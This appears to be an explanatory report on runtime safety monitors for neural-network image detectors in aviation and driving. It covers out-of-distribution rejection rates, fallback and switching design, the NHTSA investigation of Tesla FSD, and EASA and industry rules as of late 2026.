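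### Why did the monitor reject so many ordinary images?

A rejection rate of 19% is much higher than the monitor's thresholds would suggest. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example of a threshold. With four independent metrics, that threshold would reject about 4% of in-distribution images if the 1% covers both ends of each metric's range combined, or about 8% if it applies to each end separately.

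Images outside the ODD are not the main cause of the OOD monitor's rejections. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the test images, the OOD monitor rejected 19.1%, and together they rejected 34.9%, so both rejected the same 4.7%. The OOD monitor therefore rejected about 23% of the images outside the ODD and 18% of those inside it. Removing the images outside the ODD would hardly have changed its rejection rate.

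The small number of training runways is a more likely cause. The 6,410 training images came from only 22 runways, about 290 images each. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together when they set aside validation data, because such images are too similar to one another. If the correlation between two images of the same runway is 0.5, the whole set estimates an average about as precisely as 44 independent images would. The surroundings of 79 new runways, which might include desert, forest or sea, could easily fall outside the range of surroundings at the original 22.

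The beta distributions may also fit badly. If a metric's histogram has two peaks or a long tail, far more than 1% of the training images can fall outside the limits. Engineers can check this by running the monitor on the training images. A rejection rate near 19% would suggest a poor fit, whereas 4 to 8% would suggest that the new runways are responsible. The team may also have used a looser threshold than the 1% in its example.

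A better threshold would not make the metrics better at predicting errors. The network was wrong on 21% of the images that the monitor rejected and 20% of those it accepted. If the rejected images were unlike the training data, the network generalised to them with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Corrupted runway images

The same monitor was far more active when Dario and colleagues altered the images. They applied five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity to all 2,212 images. These are some of the results:

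| Corruption | Network's error rate | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild defocus blur | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Mild fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |

The monitor performed best on images with strong noise. It rejected all of them, which removed every error and discarded correct predictions for only 18% of the images. It also rejected nearly every image with mild noise, but this discarded correct predictions for 68% of the images.

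Medium frosted blur is the worst case. The network's error rate rose from 0.202 on clean images to 0.386, and the residual hazard after monitoring was 0.327. The monitor hardly responded to the blur, rejecting 19.4% of these images compared with 19.1% of clean ones. Programs that imitate frosted glass usually smooth the image and swap pixels with their neighbours. Swapping pixels changes only one of the four metrics, the edge metric. Swapping adds edges and smoothing removes them, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

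The metrics can identify bad conditions, but not which images taken in those conditions will cause errors. Within any one type and severity of corruption, the share of wrong predictions the monitor rejected was never more than about 5 percentage points higher than the share of correct ones, and in 6 of the 15 cases it was lower. The gap was wider over all 15 cases combined (82% of wrong predictions and 71% of correct ones) because the monitor rejected every image in several of the cases where the network failed most often.

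### Does it help that corruption is rare?

Dario and colleagues accept the high availability cost on corrupted images because such corruption is relatively rare in practice. This is a reasonable defence for the corrupted images themselves. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images have strong noise and the rest are like the clean test images:

| | Images | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
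|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 100 | 82 | 18 |
| Clean | 9,900 | 406 | 1,485 |

The monitor discards 1,503 correct predictions, only 18 of them on noisy images. If the noise were mild, it would discard 1,553, and the 68 on noisy images would still be a small share.

However, about 99% of the wasted predictions in the strong-noise example come from clean images, and the rarity of corruption does not reduce those. Rarity also limits the benefit, since strong noise at this rate produces only 82 errors for the monitor to catch. The monitor also catches 406 errors on clean images, but rejecting the same number of clean images at random would catch about 382.

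Widening the limits on the metrics would therefore lose little on clean images, and the monitor would probably still reject images with strong noise, which changes the metrics a lot. It would accept more images with mild corruption, but the network often performs well on those. Engineers could set the limits using images of runways left out of the histograms.

Average availability over many flights also doesn't show how outages are spread among them. Fog can last for a whole approach, so an aircraft that meets it may lose the runway detector for the entire landing, even if fog is rare. Dario and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the availability they achieved is still too low for safety-critical systems.

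### Do monitors of internal values do better?

On clean runway images, the OMS monitor was clearly better than the image metrics. For each runway detected, it takes a set of numbers from the network's last layer before the output. During development, the team recorded these numbers for correct detections and drew boxes around them, each box giving a range for every number. In operation, the monitor checks whether the numbers for a new detection fall inside a box.

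On corrupted images, the monitor lost most of this advantage. Over all 15 cases combined, it rejected 19% of wrong predictions and 17% of correct ones. With strong noise, it rejected only 6% of wrong predictions but 46% of correct ones, probably because the network often found no runway in those images. When the network detects nothing, the monitor has no values to check, so it accepts the image and misses the error.

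Other experiments confirm that giving a monitor access to the model's internal values is not enough. In their 2022 paper on evaluation, Guerin and colleagues tested monitors on a small image classifier under changed lighting. A monitor using the classifier's internal features rejected about 23% of wrong predictions and 23% of correct ones. A monitor using features from a separate autoencoder rejected 57% of wrong predictions and 45% of correct ones.

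*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compared three monitors on 79 data sets. One checked the input by trying to reconstruct it, one checked internal values and one checked the output. The monitors were no more accurate than a random one, and none was significantly better than the others. The main comparison tested how well they detected OOD images, but the study also measured their effect on a classifier's results for normal images. All three made those results worse because they cancelled too many correct answers.

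The input monitor's performance varied widely between faults. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.81 on traffic signs in simulated heavy snow but −0.28, worse than random, in heavy fog.

Li and colleagues criticise monitors of internal values from the opposite direction to Guérin and colleagues. They want to detect unfamiliar inputs, and object that these monitors measure something about the model instead. A monitor of internal features checks whether the model represents an input in an unusual way, and a monitor of confidence checks whether the model has low confidence in its choice of label. A classifier has low confidence on a blurry picture of an animal that could be a cat or a dog, even if the training data contain many such pictures.

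They also tested how well unfamiliar images can be identified from the internal features of networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a simple classifier on features from both normal and OOD images, an advantage no real monitor has. It still could not fully separate the two groups on the harder OOD sets, so the features lacked some of the information needed to tell them apart.

The two criticisms are compatible. A classifier is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, so confidence can help predict errors even if it is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. An alarm for the blurry animal would be a mistake by Li and colleagues' standard but might be right by that of Guérin and colleagues.

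### Training a monitor on the model's mistakes

Engineers can train a monitor to predict a model's errors by using examples of those errors. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) did this with simple metrics in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. They ran an object detector on street scenes and recorded whether it missed anything in each image. They also recorded the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness, the weather, the type of road and the time of day, and trained several classifiers to predict the misses from these properties.

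The monitors performed poorly. One standard method, naive Bayes, rejected 39% of the images with a miss and 40% of the others. Salvi and colleagues conclude that this method and a decision tree were about as good as a random monitor. Their own method, which learns readable rules, rejected only about 4% of the images with a miss and 2% of the others. Small differences in their table are unreliable, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but their sum ranges from about 0.40 to 0.47.

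This result is a more serious problem for scalar metrics than a badly chosen threshold would be. The classifiers could use any combination of the metrics and had thousands of labelled examples, but they could not predict the misses well. Many misses probably depend on details that these metrics don't describe, such as a car half hidden behind another.

Training a monitor on the model's mistakes can be worthwhile when the monitor has richer information about the image. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) monitored a person detector. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with a description of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. They trained it on tens of thousands of images, each labelled by whether the detector had found everyone in the picture.

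They set each monitor's threshold so that it would reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. They then measured the detector's recall on the accepted images:

| Monitor | Recall on ordinary photographs | Average recall on six unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | not given |
| Three OOD methods using internal features | 65.1–65.5% | 29.8–32.8% |
| Monitor trained on failures | 84.5% | 34.2% |

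On ordinary photographs, the OOD methods hardly helped, while the monitor trained on failures raised recall by 20 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from rejecting crowded scenes, where the detector is likely to miss at least one person. On unfamiliar images, such as cartoons, paintings and scenes in bad weather, the monitor's advantage over the best OOD method shrank to 1.4 points. On sketches, two OOD methods did better than the monitor. A monitor trained on past failures can therefore also perform worse when conditions change.

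### Why reject a prediction that might be correct?

The strongest argument for OOD monitoring is that a model can be right on an unfamiliar input without anyone having evidence that it is reliable there. Before Dario and colleagues tested their network on mildly noisy images, nobody knew it would still be right on 68% of them. Its error rate on clean images didn't guarantee its performance on noisy ones, and it could have failed on nearly all of them, as it did when the noise was strong.

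Guérin and colleagues reply that engineers can measure errors during development, so they don't need to use unfamiliarity as a substitute. This is convincing for faults that engineers can simulate or photograph, but it doesn't help with a fault nobody has thought of, because there are no labelled images of it.

For each bin of the histogram, engineers can record both the number of training images and the model's error rate on labelled images. The monitor would reject inputs in a bin with too few training images, because the model's reliability there is unknown, and inputs in a bin with a high error rate, because the model is known to fail there. If the model proves reliable on labelled images from a sparse bin, the engineers can start accepting inputs in that bin.

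Suppose labelled test images taken from 15 to 20 m, just below the DLR drone's lower altitude limit, had the same error rate as those from 20 to 25 m. Lowering the limit to 15 m would then let the monitor reject fewer images without raising the error rate on those it accepts. But if a bin's error rate is 20% and the metric doesn't distinguish the failures from the successes, as with the ordinary runway images, the monitor can only accept or reject the whole bin.

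Guérin and colleagues made a similar adjustment to a monitor that checks a classifier's internal values. They removed training images that the classifier got wrong, because those images are poor examples of safe inputs. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, but such images were often outliers that greatly enlarged the region the monitor accepts. Over the 54 tests, removing them raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

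## What should happen after an alarm, and what do regulators require?

After an alarm, the system should stop relying on the model's output and switch to a fallback that is safe without it, such as a human pilot, a simpler program or a controlled stop. A monitor only rejects inputs, so its safety benefit depends on that fallback. EASA asks developers in its guidance to monitor a model's inputs, but its rules for AI in aviation were still proposals in late 2026.

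### Discard, warn, switch or stop

The mildest response is to discard one prediction and wait for the next image, which takes little time when images arrive quickly. The DLR detector processes up to 15 frames a second. At that rate, losing ten frames delays a drone's landing by less than a second, and the drone can hover above its landing site while it waits.

The software must not treat a discarded prediction as a negative one. An empty list of boxes normally means that the detector found nobody on the pad, but deleting the boxes from a rejected image also leaves an empty list. An automatic landing system therefore needs three possible results ("person", "nobody" and "unknown") and should descend only when the result is "nobody".

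If the rejections continue, the system can warn a person, switch to a simpler system or stop. Stopping is easiest for ground vehicles. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and an aeroplane can't stop in the air.

Torens and colleagues built a "safety switch" for the DLR drone. It combines the results of the operational design domain (ODD) monitor and the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, and treats the detector's bounding boxes as reliable only if both monitors accept the input. The software draws the boxes and the monitors' results onto each frame and sends the video to a ground station. The operator sees the altitude, speed, camera angle, position relative to the permitted area and number of people detected, along with any OOD warning.

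The team's design gives the pilot a warning light and a counter that shows the total number of rejected images and the number rejected in the last 30 seconds. At 15 frames a second, the camera takes 450 images in 30 seconds, so with a false alarm rate of 1%, the 30-second count would usually be about 4 or 5 on a normal flight. If tape covered the lens and the monitor rejected every image, that count would reach 450. The pilot could tell an occasional false alarm from a persistent fault, which would be difficult with a light alone.

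The pilot also always sees the camera image and can look for people on the pad. This is a good fallback if the network fails on an unusual but clear image. It is much weaker if the lens is dirty or the drone is too high, because the pilot sees the same blurred image or tiny figures. A second camera or an observer on the ground would help more in those cases.

The team had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot, so the flights did not test an automatic response to an alarm.

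### Warning a person in time

A warning is useful only if the person has time to act on it. Torens and colleagues suggest setting warning levels inside the ODD's limits, with enough margin for the pilot's reaction. Suppose the upper altitude limit is 50 m, the drone is climbing at 2 m/s and the pilot needs five seconds to respond. The warning should then come at 40 m.

This works for altitude because it changes gradually, but glare can make a normal image useless within a few frames, which leaves no time for an early warning.

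The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

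Tesla started work on an update to this software in June 2024. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to its next stage, an engineering analysis that covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, still describes the defect as alleged. Its questions would help anyone designing a monitor. NHTSA asks how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching itself off. Each delay uses up some of the time the driver has to react, and a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 60 m in two seconds.

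The letter also asks for the software's thresholds, its counts of correct and false alarms, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it tried to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking. It asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less intrusive alert makes false alarms less annoying but may also make drivers less likely to notice a real one.

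NHTSA asked for training data and classification thresholds, which suggests that Tesla's software is a learned classifier rather than a histogram of simple metrics. Metrics such as brightness and contrast can also respond to glare and fog, but a monitor based on them would raise the same questions about delay and alerts.

### Switching to a simpler system

Engineers use the term runtime assurance for an arrangement in which a simpler, trusted system takes over when a complex one becomes unsafe. The best-known description in aviation is F3269, a standard from the American standards organisation ASTM. It has four parts:

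1. A complex function does the job but is too complicated for engineers to prove safe in advance.
2. A safety monitor checks whether the complex function is leading the aircraft towards an unsafe state.
3. A switch transfers control when the monitor detects a problem.
4. A recovery function returns the aircraft to safety.

According to Torens and colleagues, engineers can use this pattern as an alternative route to certification when the complex function can't meet the usual design standards. The monitor, switch and recovery function have to meet those standards instead.

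Cima and colleagues describe an example from the standard's 2017 edition in which the complex function is a human pilot rather than a neural network, and the other parts prevent the aircraft from flying into the ground. The pattern suits this case because height above the terrain is a clear measure of danger and climbing is usually a safe response.

They also describe an automatic taxiing system in which a neural network finds the centreline of the runway. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, if a conventional vision program gives a different result from the network, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unlike its training data. The designers did not trust the autoencoder to enforce safety, so they gave its check only a minor role.

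In the standard's original pattern, the monitor checks what the complex function does. Torens and colleagues extend the monitoring to the function's inputs, which can give an earlier warning because a dark image can be detected before the network makes a mistake. On their drone, the person detector is the complex function and the human pilot is the recovery function. If the drone leaves its ODD or an image is out-of-distribution, their design disables automatic landing and gives the pilot control.

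F3269 lets its users choose the thresholds and does not require a particular way of switching. Torens and colleagues also criticise it for giving too little guidance on how the pattern fits into the ordinary certification process.

### Switching back and forth

When a metric hovers near its limit, a system can switch repeatedly between the model and its fallback, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the altitude limit is 50 m and four consecutive readings are 49.8, 50.1, 49.9 and 50.2 m. A simple rule would switch the detector off, on and off again within a quarter of a second, faster than any pilot can take over and hand back control.

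One remedy, called hysteresis, is to use different limits for leaving the accepted range and returning to it. The drone could switch the detector off above 50 m and back on only below 48 m, so the four earlier readings would cause just one switch. With a histogram, the monitor could likewise reject values in bins that hold less than 1% of the training images, and accept inputs again only once a value falls in a bin with at least 2%.

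Engineers can also keep the detector off until a set time has passed without an alarm. But if the monitor reacts to single frames, even a short wait can keep the detector off for most of a normal flight. With a false alarm rate of 1% per frame and a wait of ten seconds, or 150 frames, the detector is on for only 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%, of the flight if the frames are independent.

Requiring three rejected frames in a row before switching would reduce such false alarms to about one every 19 hours and delay the response by only two frames, or about 0.13 seconds. But this calculation also assumes that frames are independent. If the overall rate is still 1% but a false alarm is followed by another in the next frame 90% of the time, the monitor would switch about 44 times an hour, and the detector would be off for about seven minutes of every hour. Engineers should therefore test a switching rule on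 recordings of whole flights.

The strictest rule is to leave the model off for the rest of the flight after the first alarm. Torens and colleagues raise the question of whether to do this but do not settle it. If inputs often left the ODD, the model would rarely be available, so its developers would need to make it more reliable, restrict where it operates or provide a fallback that does the job nearly as well. With independent frames and a 1% false alarm rate, a rule triggered by a single frame would turn the detector off for the rest of the flight in less than seven seconds on average.

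Torens and colleagues also recommend reducing a system's functions gradually where possible, so that the pilot does not lose everything at once without warning.

### When there is no safe fallback

Rejecting an input is safe only if the system has a safe alternative. If the DLR detector wrongly reports a person on the pad, or if the monitor rejects its images, the air taxi can wait, ask a pilot for help or fly to another landing site. Any of these options can become unavailable. Fog at one site may also cover the next, and many aircraft could need the same alternative at once. Torens and colleagues add that an attacker could deliberately cause false detections at several sites.

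Whether an alternative is safe also depends on the situation. Cima and colleagues point out that braking to a standstill may be reasonable for a car or a taxiing aircraft, but not on a motorway or an active runway. Even a safe stop can block other users, so airlines and air traffic controllers may not accept a system that stops often.

Frequent rejections can also cause problems when nobody is in immediate danger. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied Google's eye-screening system in clinics in Thailand, where it rejected many photographs because of poor image quality. Rejecting a bad photograph is better than guessing, but the patient still needs a result, so somebody has to take a better photograph or arrange for a specialist to examine the eye. If neither is possible that day, the patient leaves without being screened.

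Developers can estimate how much alarms will disrupt work before they introduce a system. If a clinic screens 50 patients a day and the monitor rejects 20% of them, the clinic needs a plan for ten patients a day. For an aircraft, developers would count the landing approaches on which the detector becomes unavailable, not the rejected images.

### Can a monitor make up for an unreliable model?

Cima and colleagues accept that runtime assurance can work in some cases but reject it as a general substitute for showing that the model itself is reliable.

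Cima and colleagues doubt that engineers can always build a simple monitor, because recognising danger may be as hard as the original task. To check whether a detector has missed a person, for example, a monitor would have to find people in images. If it could do that more reliably than the detector, engineers could use it as the detector. Cima and colleagues conclude that in such cases it is better to put the extra complexity into the main system.

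They also argue that a perfect monitor would not make the model work. Suppose a runway detector fails on every foggy image and the monitor rejects all of them. In fog, the aircraft then receives no runway position instead of a wrong one, so the detector still can't help it land.

Their last objection is that the combined system's behavior can be hard to predict. A switch may transfer control at a bad moment, or the recovery function may start from a state in which nobody tested it. They compare the pattern with safety arrangements that failed in the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

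A scalar monitor avoids the first objection because it doesn't repeat the model's task. Checking whether a drone is between 20 and 50 m above the ground takes a subtraction and two comparisons. An engineer can test this code thoroughly and explain every alarm. The monitor can also be independent of the network, so that errors in the network's weights don't affect it.

The monitor is simple because it checks only whether the conditions are familiar, not whether the model is right. A monitor has to catch 90% of wrong predictions to cut the number that reach the pilot to a tenth. On ordinary runway images, Dario and colleagues' image metrics caught about 20%. A monitor that catches so few errors doesn't justify accepting a less reliable network.

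The practical disagreement is therefore about how much credit developers should get for a monitor. In aviation, developers have to produce more evidence for a component when its failure would have worse consequences. Cima and colleagues would hold the network, its tracking software and its OOD monitor together to a high standard, even when a runtime-assurance system surrounds them. They still consider OOD monitoring essential, because the measured error rate applies only if the operational inputs come from the intended distribution. It seems right to use a scalar monitor this way, to support the evidence that a model is good but not as a substitute for it.

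### What EASA's guidance asks for

EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Torens and colleagues discuss these objectives from it:

| Objective | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| DA-02 | Write down the model's requirements, including ODD monitoring, detection of OOD inputs and data recording |
| EXP-05 | Enable the system to monitor whether its inputs are within the specified limits, in both range and distribution |
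| EXP-06 and EXP-07 | Enable it to monitor whether its outputs meet the specified limits on performance and confidence |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
| EXP-19 | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act |
| SRM-01 and SRM-02 | Decide whether the remaining risk requires another layer of protection, and add one if it does |

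EXP-05 is the most relevant to the histogram method. Its first half, range, is straightforward to check because a monitor can compare every altitude with the limits in the ODD and record each violation.

The second half, distribution, is harder because a single input doesn't have a distribution. Developers therefore need to check single inputs and also compare windows of inputs drawn from enough independent flights.

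The comparison must also use the right distribution. EXP-05 refers to the specified limits, whereas a training histogram shows the data that engineers happened to collect. If an ODD specifies that altitudes should be evenly spread between 20 and 50 m, each of the six 5 m bins should hold about 17% of the inputs. In the earlier single-peak example, the training bins held between 6% and 28%, so a monitor using that histogram could raise an alarm even when the drone was operating exactly as specified. The developers should first correct the training data or the specification.

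Even when both checks succeed, they cover only the chosen metrics, but EXP-05 concerns the conditions in which the developers can guarantee the model's performance. Separate histograms also can't verify the dependencies between parameters that EASA includes in its definition of the ODD.

Scalar metrics also suit EXP-09 because they take up little space. An uncompressed colour image from the DLR detector, at 1,280 by 960 pixels, takes about 3.7 megabytes, so an hour of video at 15 frames a second would take almost 200 gigabytes. Four metrics per frame, at four bytes each, take less than one megabyte an hour. Investigators would still want the images from just before and after each alarm, because the metrics alone may not explain what happened.

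If developers add a protective layer under SRM-02, EASA expects them to be able to disable the model's output, provide a recovery system and show that the protective measures are independent of one another. The DLR prototype did not meet the last condition in hardware, because the network and the monitors shared a computer and a crash could have stopped both.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

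The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is developing the formal requirements in a separate rulemaking task, RMT.0742. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to the different areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*).

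Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

EASA also released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human user may be absent. Such a system could not rely on a pilot to take over after an alarm, so it would need an automatic fallback.

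Industry is writing its own standard for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. SAE International calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, calls it ED-324. A joint committee formed in 2019 is responsible for it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee was then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish supporting information and worked use cases by the end of June 2027.

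In the meantime, EASA's conference paper recommends that aviation authorities hold early, non-binding technical discussions with developers. It suggests asking how the developers will detect data drift and loss of performance after the system enters service, and whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", so the people who see a warning light also need training and a workable procedure.
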